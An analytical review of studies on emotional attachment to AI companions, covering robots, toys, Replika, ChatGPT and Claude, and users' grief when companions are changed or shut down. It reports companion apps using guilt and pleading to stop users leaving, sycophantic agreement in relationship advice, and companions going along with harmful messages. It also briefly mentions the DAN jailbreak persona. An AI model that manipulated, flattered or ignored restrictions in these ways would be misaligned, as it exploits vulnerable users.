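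Recent studies of AI robots are mixed. According to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, 30 older people who lived with an AI care robot for two months became less lonely than 30 who did not. Users of Hyodol, a Korean robot doll that looks and talks like a seven-year-old grandchild, showed no significant change. The review also describes interviews with 17 older people in London and eight patients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka about a robot run by a language model. They thought it could provide company, but were concerned about delays (which can be more awkward in person than in a text chat), turn-taking, the depth of its conversation, and robots replacing human contact.

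Hardly any of these studies show what happens once the robot is no longer new. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found no link between the length of a study and its effect, but the studies that stated a length lasted twelve weeks at most. Rebola and Malle (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of Older Adults’ Acceptance of Robot Companions*, followed 19 people with a robotic pet for six months. Their loneliness didn't fall, but they had not been very lonely at the start. The evidence is more encouraging for people with dementia. *Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia* reports that gains in social participation, mostly from studies of the robotic seal PARO, persisted at follow-up. However, these gains don't show that people became less lonely, and the robot may still seem new to someone with severe memory loss.

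### AI toys

*Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) contrasts Mattel's Hello Barbie, a doll that could reply only within narrow limits, with newer toys such as Curio, Chatty Bear and Bondu. The newer toys run on language models like those behind adult chatbots. They can converse freely, but can also get facts wrong or say something unsuitable for a child.

In *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), young children brought a familiar toy to class, decided what an AI version of it should be like, and then talked to it. They tested the character and responded when it behaved unexpectedly. The children knew the toy before it could talk, whereas users of companions such as Replika usually start with conversation and may add a body later. A child who has slept beside a bear for years might reject it if the model gives it the wrong personality, or might trust whatever it says because they are already attached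 to the bear.

In *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026), researchers asked parents to consider a child who becomes happier and more talkative after getting an AI toy, but calls it a best friend and tells it things the parents have never heard. They asked whether the parents would accept this and whether the toy should be allowed to learn how to engage the child more. In another scenario, which might be an example of sycophancy, the toy joins an angry child in mocking a classmate, and the child laughs and feels better.

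Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial testing whether AI toys make children more attached or less lonely. Experiments with robots in education have measured other outcomes. *Exploring child engagement in a multi-robot tutor-peer learning scenario* cites one in which learners remembered more vocabulary from a physical robot than from an avatar or a voice. This may be because the robot held their attention better, rather than because they formed a bond with it.

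### Romantic agents and the brain

Siyu Jin and colleagues tried to separate the effects of an agent's looks and conversation in *Falling in love with AI virtual agents*. They assigned 117 female students at a Chinese university to four groups. All the women met a male character cast as an old friend, in scenes of mutual support and romantic confession. He was either attractive or unattractive, and the women either read his lines as fixed text or had a live conversation with a language model. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Brain scans shed light on why women develop romantic feelings for AI* that romantic interest at this first meeting was strongest when he was both attractive and responsive. Responsive conversation made no difference when he was unattractive.

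In the second experiment, Jin and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 42 women while the women recalled attractive virtual agents and, for comparison, their boyfriends. The experiment also used photographs of the boyfriends. More interactive agents produced more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning, and in the angular gyrus, which is involved in memory. Activity also rose in areas that deal with bodily sensation (the primary somatosensory cortex and the neighbouring subcentral area) and sight (the visual association areas). It fell in the supramarginal gyrus, which helps people tell their own emotions from someone else's. The researchers suspect that the women were projecting their own feelings onto the agent.

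Hedrih describes the patterns as very similar to those of real romantic love, but such a similarity would not show that the women felt love, because each of these regions takes part in many mental activities. A lively conversation also leaves more to remember and picture than a page of fixed text, which could engage memory and visual areas without any romance. The listed regions distinguished more interactive agents from less interactive ones, which doesn't show that agents and boyfriends affect the brain alike. Earlier scans of people in love highlighted reward areas deep in the brain, none of which is on the list. A stronger test would check whether the pattern increases with a woman's attachment to the agent, and whether it is absent when she recalls a friend or a film character she likes.

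### Realism, unease and plain text

People who meet lifelike agents often describe reacting before they have time to think. For *Social robot or digital avatar, users interact with this AI technology*, Viljoen and Day (2024) interviewed 15 people in New Zealand, Australia and Europe. One had reached out to touch an avatar's hair, and another had smiled back at a robot. When a third frowned, the avatar's eyes turned glassy, as if it were hurt. Viljoen and Day report that the more human an agent looked, the more alive it seemed, and that people forgot they were dealing with a machine. But a reflex such as returning a smile is not a bond. The participant who described "a bit of a spiritual connection" with an avatar attributed it to the time they had spent together and did not mention the avatar's looks.

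In *Can People Really Fall in Love with AI Agents or Metahumans?*, Abdallah Hussein Sham expects realism to strengthen attachment. For a doctorate at Tallinn University, Sham developed software that reads a person's facial expression and has an agent respond with a fitting one. Sham argues that such mirroring can feel surprisingly intimate, even to someone who knows the agent is artificial. Sham's expectation about realism is a forecast, because the software was meant for uses such as interactive media, not companions, and Sham notes that most AI romance so far has happened through text.

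The best-known objection to realism is the uncanny valley. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori, who proposed it in 1970, expected people to like a robot more as it became more human-like, but much less when small flaws spoiled an almost human figure. He expected their liking to recover only if the likeness became nearly perfect. *How Users Perceive and Respond to Digital Humans*, a research review, reports that human-like avatars were associated with greater closeness in virtual reality, but that some combinations of realism and lifelike movement made avatars eerie and less trustworthy.

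Unease can also come from knowing what a figure is. According to ScienceBlog's *We may not be ready for realistic robot companions*, 106 American students watched an edited scene from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a lonely woman talks to an AI companion. Some saw her talk to a voice and others to a realistic robot. Advanced Science News' *People prefer voice companions to human-like robots* reports a preference for the voice. A human actor played the robot, so his face lacked the small flaws Mori had in mind. The students were also judging a fictional woman's companion, and might have felt differently about one of their own.

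PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* describes an experiment in which people watched a video demonstration of augmented reality and imagined a chatbot sitting beside them. They reported feeling closer to the chatbot and less interested in offline relationships when it was emotionally intelligent. Their reactions to an imagined chatbot may not match how they would behave after a month with such a companion.

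People form strong bonds with agents through text, so an agent doesn't need a body to attract attachment. AlphaGalileo's *Romantic relationships with AI evolve in a similar way to human ones* reports on 17 people in romances with ChatGPT, Replika and similar services, some of which led to dependence or to something like a break-up. A body could still add something, since these were people for whom a chatbot was enough. *What factors attract people to play romantic video games?* (Koike, Loughnan and colleagues, 2020) reports from surveys of Japanese players that a human-like voice and touch were important to the relationship.

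Text has an advantage because users can imagine whatever face they like, with no avatar to contradict it. A companion on a phone is also easier to stay close to than a robot, because people take their phones to work and leave robots at home. A face or body probably strengthens a bond when it suits the user and weakens it when it doesn't, so realism alone predicts little about the bond's strength. Companion apps could test this by randomly giving new users a text-only companion, an avatar the company chose or one they designed themselves, and then comparing how much they missed it during a week without access.

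## Conversation records, user communities and interviews

People who start using an AI companion on their own leave evidence that the experiments lack, in the screenshots they post, the chats they donate to researchers, and the records on company servers. This evidence shows what users and companions wrote to each other, but seldom what happened to the users afterward.

### How companions respond to feelings

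*Illusions of Intimacy* draws on more than 30,000 conversations that users posted as screenshots in 2022 and 2023 in Reddit forums for Replika, Character.AI, Chai and similar services. Most are short excerpts, with a median of five turns. Software trained on Reddit comments gave each message a score between 0 and 1 for each of eight emotions: joy, love, optimism, surprise, sadness, fear, anger and disgust.

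The emotions expressed in the companions' replies followed those in users' messages. When a user's message scored 0.3 higher for joy, the reply scored about 0.1 higher on average. The link for anger was about a third as strong as for joy. Overall, companions expressed more joy and optimism than users did, and less anger and disgust.

The researchers conclude that companions amplify emotion, but the emotion in the replies shifted only a third as much as in the messages. Their evidence is that companions answered very emotional messages with more emotion than usual, as any attentive listener would. One of their tests for mirroring was almost certain to succeed because it checked whether the similarity between message and reply was above zero, using scores that can't be negative. Their comparison with randomly paired conversations is more convincing, and the real pairs did match better. But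 this could be because they shared a topic, since two people discussing a funeral will both use sad words whether or not one is comforting the other.

About 27% of the conversations contained something that moderation software rated as extremely harmful, and users usually introduced it. The researchers used the language model GPT-4.1 to classify the companions' replies. Companions went along with roughly 60–70% of sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones, and rarely refused. When users expressed thoughts of self-harm, companions politely refused about 12% of the time and gave no coherent answer about 27% of the time. When one user wrote that nobody would miss them and that they would try to end their life that night, the companion answered "Goodbye."

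That reply is alarming however rare it is, but the percentages are rough. GPT-4.1 agreed with human judges on only 61% of the 100 replies they checked. A violent message may also be part of an adventure story, in which case the user wanted the companion to play along. Few people post screenshots of uneventful conversations, so 27% can't be the rate for ordinary conversations. Other forum members often treated harmful replies as a joke, which gives people a reason to provoke more of them.

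### How common attachment is on ChatGPT and Claude

Companies can study conversations that users haven't posted publicly. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling someone "sweetie". The OpenAI and MIT team focused on people who used ChatGPT by voice, and followed some of the heaviest users for three months.

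Even among about 6,000 of these heavy users, most triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Someone can evidently talk to ChatGPT for hours a day without much emotion. Most people's habits changed little over the three months, though small groups became more emotional or less so. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in the users' lives caused these changes.

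The classifiers seem to detect something real, because users who said in a survey that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered them more often. That check covers only about 400 mostly English-speaking respondents. The classifiers also rely on the words in a conversation, so they would miss a lonely person who asks only for recipes.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an estimate for all users. In a given week, about 0.15% of them show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, as do 0.03% of messages. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to a press figure cited by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*. So

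800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people.

Some of those 1.2 million users may not be attached. OpenAI warns that software looking for something rare will also flag people who don't have it. Suppose that 800,000 users were attached that week and the software found 80% of them, or 640,000. If it also wrongly flagged 0.07% of everybody else, it would add about 560,000 people, for a total of 1.2 million. Nearly half of the people flagged would not be attached.

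The estimate could also be too low. OpenAI looks for attachment that seems to harm relationships or well-being or interfere with obligations, so it may leave out someone who loves ChatGPT and still has a full life. The estimate also covers only one week, and more people would show such attachment over a year.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classed 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations as emotional or personal. In most of these, people sought advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. These figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's because they count conversations instead of people. Someone who asks Claude for help with code forty times a week and confides in it every night has forty conversations about code and seven about their life, so counting conversations understates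 their attachment.

Anthropic also trains Claude to discourage romantic roleplay, and the analysis left out creative writing, which may include some companionship. A few long conversations began as coaching or counselling and turned into companionship. Users' language generally became slightly more positive between the first three messages and the last three. Claude may have cheered them up, but people also tend to begin with the problem and finish with thanks.

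Sharma and colleagues provide newer figures, from 1.5 million Claude conversations in one week of December 2025. They graded attachment on four levels. At the most severe level, a user's sense of self had become bound up with the AI, as in "I don't know who I am without you". This level appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. They report that their classifier's ratings were within one level of human judges' ratings over 95% of the time, but this measure counts confusing "moderate" with "severe" as a success, and that distinction matters most here.

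More attached users were also more likely to show signs of having acted on a false belief or on a decision they had handed to Claude. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, saying "it wasn't me". Attachment may have made them more trusting, or a personal crisis may have led to both the attachment and the actions. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a risk of this kind received more approval than average. This may be an example of what Kirk and colleagues call social reward hacking.

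An AI can also affect a relationship without being anyone's companion. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that users asked what to do in their own lives in about 6% of conversations sampled in March and April 2026, and 12% of those conversations concerned relationships. Claude was sycophantic in 25% of the relationship conversations, compared with 9% of all guidance conversations. It often agreed that a partner or friend was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

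### Companionship that users don't report

Surveys may miss companionship because people describe it as something else. *The Rise of AI Companions* found that 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, while 92.9% of those who donated their chats had at least one conversation that a language model classed as companionship. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (Lin and Hou, 2026) cites these figures as showing that students underestimate their emotional engagement with AI. But the figures come from American adults who used Character.AI, not from students in general.

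The gap is also smaller than it looks. The lower figure covers all 1,131 people in the survey and the higher one only the 237 who donated chats. The two figures also measure different things, since a main reason for using chatbots is much more demanding than one conversation. The donors gave about 20 conversations each. If only 13% of conversations were companionable and these fell at random, the share of people with at least one would still be

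1 − 0.87²⁰ ≈ 94%.

Companionable conversations were far more common than that. Emotional or social support came up in 80% of the donated sessions and romantic roleplay in 68%. Some of this was probably storytelling, because Character.AI lets people play out scenes with fictional characters, and a user may write a love scene without feeling attached to the character. The donated chats could also understate or overstate how common these conversations are, since people may have kept back their most intimate ones, or those proudest of a relationship may have been the most willing to share it.

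The same people's written survey answers are better evidence for a gap. When asked to describe their relationship with a chatbot in their own words, 51% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Among those who had given a main reason other than companionship for using chatbots, 47% used such terms. Many people apparently come for entertainment and also find company.

The donated chats also show how much some users confide. Among conversations with high self-disclosure, 61% dealt with emotional distress and 18% with suicidal thoughts. People who had joined to talk to fictional characters sometimes told them about these problems.

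### When users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first measured how often users say goodbye, which gives the app a chance to persuade them to stay. Users said goodbye in 11.5% of conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion, and in 23.2% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of the longest.

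The team then audited six apps: PolyBuzz, Character.AI, Talkie, Chai, Replika and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said it had to go. Across 1,200 farewells, 37% of the replies used one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies made the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"). Others offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie the companion had just taken, pleaded with the user, or described physically holding the user back.

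Only the apps' replies were real, although De Freitas and colleagues call these real farewells. A companion might behave differently towards someone it has talked to for a year. If users of these apps say goodbye about as often as those of Flourish and Cleverbot, a manipulative reply would appear in about 4–9% of conversations, much less than 37%. The most devoted users, who have the longest conversations, would see more of these replies. The audit also cannot show that a company planned the tactics, because a language model trained on romantic fiction might produce a plea when told to play a devoted partner.

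The researchers tested whether the tactics work in four experiments with a total of 3,300 American adults. In controlled chats, manipulative replies increased the time people spent and the number of messages and words they wrote after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People usually write little after saying goodbye, so even a large multiple may mean only a few more messages.

People stayed out of curiosity about what the companion had to tell them, or because its attempt to keep them made them angry and they wanted to answer back, rather than out of enjoyment. Neither motive matches De Freitas's later explanation, an urge to give care, but the participants were members of the public who had no long relationship with the companion to protect.

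In the last experiment, the same tactics made people feel manipulated, and made them more inclined to stop using the app and more likely to speak badly of it. Needy and coercive messages had the worst effects. Managers who judge a design by session length could easily miss this, because sessions get longer immediately but users may not quit until weeks later.

### Communities of people with AI partners

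The Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI has more than 27,000 members and, despite its name, is open to people with AI partners of any gender. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. About 37% mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. Replika users have their own forum, which partly explains the difference.

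In 10.2% of posts, users had bonded with an AI unintentionally while doing something else, such as a creative project, and in 6.5% they had deliberately looked for a companion. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that AI companionship rarely begins intentionally. This conclusion is too strong because the deliberate searches make up about two in five of the posts in these two groups, and most posts fell into neither.

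Members put a lot of work into their AI partners. One advises others to tell a companion when a reply is "too sterile" and to praise replies that sound right. Another has the companion draw random numbers for its mood, health and hunger so that it isn't the same every day. Some wear wedding rings, and one member worried about forcing a companion into a romance it might not want. These users have created much of the character they love, so a strong bond can form even when the company did not try to encourage one.

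A member with borderline personality disorder said that talking to people was exhausting because of constantly watching for signs of rejection. Conversations with an AI named Solin were restful and left the member with energy for "talking more to my human friends". This possible benefit resembles a secure base in attachment theory, but the evidence is one person's description, and nobody observed the friendships.

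The researchers' classifier found that 25.4% of posts described a clear overall benefit and 3.0% overall harm. It also found emotional dependence in 9.5%, avoidance of real relationships in 4.3% and suicidal thoughts in 1.7%. These are shares of posts, not of users. Someone who posts a wedding photograph may be emotionally dependent without mentioning it, so the absence of a complaint isn't evidence that the user is doing well. When a second language model classified the same posts, its results agreed only moderately with those of the first.

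The forum's membership and rules also affect what appears there. People whose AI relationship ended badly have little reason to stay, and members vote popular posts to the top. Moderators ban discussion of whether AI is conscious because it tends to derail conversations, so the posts can't show how many members believe their partner feels something. About a sixth of the posts are about grief over changed or lost companions.

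In China, much of the discussion takes place on Xiaohongshu, a social network with more than 450 million users, nearly 70% of them women. An influencer called Lisa drew wide attention there in 2024 with posts about her boyfriend DAN, a persona used to get ChatGPT to ignore its restrictions. She introduced him to her mother, who praised him for looking after her daughter. For *'My Dataset of Love'*, Wang, Pang and Hui (2025) collected 1,766 posts and 60,925 comments about such romances and interviewed 23 people, 12 of whom had an AI partner.

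They found that users confided readily in their AI partners because they did not fear being judged. Like Banks, they describe the relationships as reciprocal, since what a user writes changes how the partner behaves. One woman called her AI partner her soulmate "compared to my husband". Her comment shows that a companion can compete with a spouse in a user's mind, but it does not show whether her marriage was unhappy before she started using the AI.

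These forums give conflicting impressions of who has an AI companion. *Illusions of Intimacy* infers that members of the forums it studied are disproportionately young men who cope badly with stress, based on the other forums they visit. Xiaohongshu's users, by contrast, are mostly women. Each description may be right about its own forum, but neither covers people who have a companion and never post about it.

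### Interviews and the amplifier effect

Interviews can suggest why similar companions affect people so differently. Lin and Hou interviewed seven American undergraduates who had romantic partners and used ChatGPT several times a week. Those who described themselves as securely attached used ChatGPT to sort out their thoughts and still went to their partners for support. Those who described themselves as avoidant used it to keep from opening up, and one called it "a crutch so I don't have to be vulnerable to another human being."

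Yang and Oshio found no correlation between avoidance towards people and avoidance towards AI. Judging from the students' accounts, this may be because some avoidant people keep AI at a distance too, while others confide in it because it isn't a person, so the two groups cancel out in an average. Seven students are too few to establish this. The interviewers also explained the attachment styles and had each student choose one before asking about ChatGPT, which may have led the students to give answers that matched their choice.

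After more than 62 hours of interviews with 30 people in intimate relationships with AI, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *The AI Amplifier Effect* that a companion intensifies the emotional state a person is already in. Because the companion is always available and rarely resists, someone who is recovering may gain confidence from it, while someone withdrawing from other people may withdraw further. Pang and colleagues therefore suggest that designers add some friction to these relationships and help users reflect on where they are heading.

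The idea fits the mixed evidence, perhaps too easily, because it can explain a user's improvement as amplified strength and their decline as amplified distress. Interviewers who meet someone months into a relationship also have to rely on that person's memory of how they felt before it began, and someone who is now unhappy may remember having been unhappy all along. All 30 participants were still in their relationships and came from a Chinese-language community devoted to them, so the sample leaves out people who tried an AI partner and lost interest. Pang and Wang also worked on the Xiaohongshu study, so the two projects are not fully independent.

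The amplifier effect can be tested. If companions intensify whatever state people are in, users who start out well should improve and those who start out badly should get worse, so the differences between them should grow. If companions mainly make up for missing social contact, the differences should shrink, because the loneliest people have the most to gain. In Murayama and Takase's robot trial, the people with the least social contact improved most, which is slight evidence against amplification. However, the trial's elderly participants were hearing from human operators and may have little in common with people who fall in love with ChatGPT.

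## What happens when a companion is changed or shut down

When a company suddenly alters or closes a companion, researchers can compare users' dated posts from before and after, rather than relying on users' memories as interviewers do. Researchers call this a natural experiment because the decision comes from outside the relationship. It provides weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because everyone usually loses the companion at once, so there is no comparable group that keeps it.

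### Replika without erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content in the app. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject". Some users called their companions "lobotomized", according to *"Death" of a Chatbot*. Seven weeks later, the company let people who had signed up before February return to the old version.

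In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts made on Reddit's Replika forums in January and February 2023. After the change, posts rose from 93 to 374 a day, and the share that were negative rose from about 25% to 38%. Negativity did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or around a later Replika update, so neither the season nor updates in general explain the increase. Posts with phrases that suggest mental health problems, such as "I want to die", rose from 4 to 63 (from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts).

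Those 63 posts are alarming, but the percentages compare different groups of users. Upset users had a new reason to post and contented users did not, so the posts could have become much gloomier even if the average user's mood changed less. Following the same accounts through the change would have avoided this problem. Money also mattered. The word "refund" appeared in 321 posts after the change, and someone who had paid $299.99 for a lifetime subscription could be furious without grieving for the companion. The researchers read 100 of the posts that their software had labeled sad. In 60, the writer was sad about changes to Replika, and in 40, the writer felt the companion was gone altogether.

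De Freitas and colleagues think users grieved because the character they knew seemed to have been replaced by another. To test this, they ran two experiments in which users of various companion apps imagined an update and rated how much they would mourn their original companion.

| Imagined update | Average mourning, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| First experiment: no change | 8.5 |
| First experiment: the companion turns cold | 50.6 |
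| First experiment: it turns cold, but users can restore the old version | 39.0 |
| Second experiment: no change | 13.9 |
| Second experiment: it understands language better | 21.4 |
| Second experiment: it can talk to 8,000 other users and love 600 of them | 40.0 |

The last result fits the story of the researcher on Soul who grew jealous of her AI boyfriend's other "wives". Participants agreed that the update made the companion more capable, but still expected to mourn. The option to restore the old version reduced the mourning they expected, though it remained well above the level for an unchanged companion. These are predictions about an imaginary event, and they are fairly mild, since a score of about 50 means that the average participant neither agreed nor disagreed that they would mourn. Most participants had no subscription and thought of their companion as a friend, so they were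 quite different from the subscribers who filled the Replika forums.

### The last days of Soulmate

Unlike Replika's users, who still had a companion with the same name and face, users of Soulmate, a smaller app that closed in 2023, lost theirs entirely. They realised the app was in trouble a few days before they lost access. Banks noticed their discussions online and obtained ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American. Fifty-eight users answered her open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most described the loss as a death, and some meant this literally. A few were only disappointed, according to Syracuse iSchool, Banks's university department.

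How users coped depended partly on what they thought the companion was. Some believed its personality could move and tried to "reincarnate" it on another service. Others thought it was inseparable from Soulmate and grieved its loss as a permanent death, as Lai (2026) explains when reviewing Banks's work in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. Each group was partly right, because a user can copy a persona and old conversations to another app but not the model that generated the replies, and a different model may reproduce the same character poorly.

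Soulmate's users had several days' warning, which gave them a chance to say goodbye. Banks's study cannot show whether the warning helped, because it had no group that lost a companion without one. *"Death" of a Chatbot* argues that people find more closure when they end the relationship themselves than when a platform ends it for them. That is plausible, but people who choose to leave were probably more prepared for the relationship to end.

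### GPT-4o withdrawn, restored and retired

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o as an option for paying customers. In September it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. People who had kept GPT-4o could therefore lose it in the conversations where they most wanted it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

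Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". A business owner complained of losing a creative partner without notice. Japanese users grieved too. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English posts, includes one from a Japanese user who had cried all morning and wanted the option to choose the old model again.

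Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned private grievances into a campaign about users' rights. Lai checked whether posts that complained more bluntly about lost choice also used more language about rights. But a person who writes that OpenAI took away their choice is already close to claiming a right to choose, so a link would be weak evidence that one led to the other.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers the whole episode, using 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. Most posts gave no reason, so those in the first group make up only about 15% of all posts clear enough to classify. Only 2.3% were mainly about switching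 to something else.

Many users said that GPT-5 was cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, disputes that the newer ones lost their empathy. If so, users may have missed a familiar manner more than a kinder one. The paper also reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. A company can expect more protest when it tries to withdraw a model that encourages such reliance more strongly.

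GPT-4o was removed, brought back and removed again, which could have made an unusually good natural experiment. If the same users had slept badly in early August, recovered when the model came back and slept badly again in February, it would have been hard to attribute that pattern to other events in their lives. Neither Lai nor Wu measured this, because they studied posts rather than people's health.

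### China's agents in July 2026

China's new rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao ended their companion features that day, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) also lists Tencent's Yuanbao among the services that announced a suspension.

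What users could save depended on the company. Doubao gave them three months to move their characters to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, before deleting them permanently on 15 October. The two apps' servers are not connected, so users doubted that their characters would be the same after the move. Qwen closed the feature at once. The blog post *Loving Something Unsupervised* reports that Qwen offered no way to export or move an agent. If so, Qwen's users lost their histories just as the new rules confirmed their right to copy them. The post also reports that Yuanbao had closed its feature about two weeks before Qwen did.

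Sixth Tone describes no counselling or farewell from either company. A 24-year-old postgraduate in Kunming had talked for more than five hours a day to Scaramouche, a companion based on a video-game character. She credited him with pulling her out of self-doubt. Before the closure she saved screenshots of their conversations, and afterwards she used text-to-speech to preserve his voice. She built similar agents on other platforms, but they all disappointed her.

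Another woman had modelled an agent on her ex-boyfriend, using recordings of his voice, and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it in under a year. Talking to it had become an addiction that made her cling to the past. When Doubao withdrew the agent, she joined a group campaigning for users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a copy on a third platform. Neither replacement felt the same. She would gladly pay to have the original back, although she seems to be the kind of user the rules were meant to protect.

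A third user, who wrote stories with her agents and did not treat them as companions, was also upset. She gave up on Maoxiang because it showed advertisements and its characters easily broke character. Doubao had more than 8 million agents in May 2024 and was much larger by 2026, but no published figure separates partners and confidants from characters in a story, so we don't know how many people lost a companion they loved that July.

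### Character.AI in the bankruptcy court

Character.AI's users have faced long uncertainty rather than a sudden loss. On 12 October 2026, the company entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a business keep running while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports that the chief executive blamed legal costs, the difficulty of making a profit and investors' fear of lawsuits. According to the company's filings, at least 2 million children were among its monthly users, who spent about two hours a day on the platform.

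In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), Character.ai warned that it would wind down the platform if it received no suitable bid. Users could export their data or delete their accounts. The notice linked to a page of support resources but gave no advice on losing a companion. Subscribers could expect advance notice of changes to paid features, but the company did not tell other users how much warning they would get before a closure.

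Press reports give several prices for the company because they describe different bids. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition opened with $10 million for the app. It won the auction in December with what *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* calls "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), so more than $7 million is in some other form. Disney is paying a separate $20 million to license some of the technology, without the app or the chats. Judge Brendan Shannon has yet to approve the sales and will hear the case on 7 and 8 December. The company hopes to complete them around the end of the month.

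The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the terms on which Smirks and Pangs would receive Character.AI users' conversations in a sale. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The records include conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, users' IP addresses, and risk scores the company had given some users. Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that, under the contract, the chats would move without further consent and the company's privacy promises would end at closing. The attorneys general also complained that the buyer would not have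 to honour requests to delete data.

At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to examine the sale. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the ombudsman and the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog had objected to Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, but withdrew their objections once the firm disclosed its financial backer. Those objections were separate from the states' complaint about the data.

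Character.AI now promises that no under-18 account will go to the buyer, which answers part of the objection. The promise cannot protect children who registered as adults unless the company identifies them, and teenagers could lose any characters and chat histories they still have there. For adults, the company argues that it has to transfer the chats so that people can keep their companions. That justifies transferring the chats, but not dropping the old privacy promises. The court could require the buyer to keep those promises, and users could choose whether to have their chats moved or deleted.

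### What grief shows about attachment

Grief is good evidence that someone has lost something they valued and cannot easily replace. It is therefore evidence of separation distress, but much weaker evidence of the other three features of an attachment bond. A viewer can grieve for weeks over a cancelled television series they never turned to for comfort. Some of these users described more than grief. In one post in Lai's collection, a user called GPT-4o "my safe haven", and the student in Kunming relied on Scaramouche when other people were unkind to her.

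Their failure to find substitutes resembles Lakhan's proposed test, in which an attached person rejects an equally capable replacement. But the replacements were often worse. An agent that shows advertisements and forgets its character would also disappoint users with no attachment to it, such as a novelist using it to write fiction.

Grief also doesn't show whether the companion was good for its user. People grieve for bad marriages as well as good ones. The woman who lost the copy of her ex-boyfriend might be happier in a year, or she might have lost the only thing that made her evenings bearable. Someone would have to talk to her again in a year to find out. De Freitas and colleagues followed the Replika forums for less than a month after the change, and on almost every day of that period posts were more negative than before it.

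The people who post are also unusual. Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. Wu's came from 6,270, or about one for every 130,000 of the people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. Many more users may have been sad without using the hashtag, and many may have carried on with GPT-5. The surveys behind the claim that Replika users feel closer to their companion than to their best friend have a similar problem, because De Freitas and colleagues recruited for them in Replika's online communities. The people in one survey felt about as close to their human colleagues as to apps and brands. But someone in despair may not post at all, so forum posts can make grief look more common than it is and still leave out the worst cases.

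A company that has to close a companion could learn much more about how the loss affects users, at little cost. Doubao, for example, had three months before it deleted its agents. It could have switched them off for randomly chosen groups of users at different times, and asked all users about their sleep, mood and friendships throughout. Comparing users who had already lost an agent with those still waiting would show how much harm the loss itself did, apart from the distress of knowing it was coming.

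### When a protective rule causes the loss

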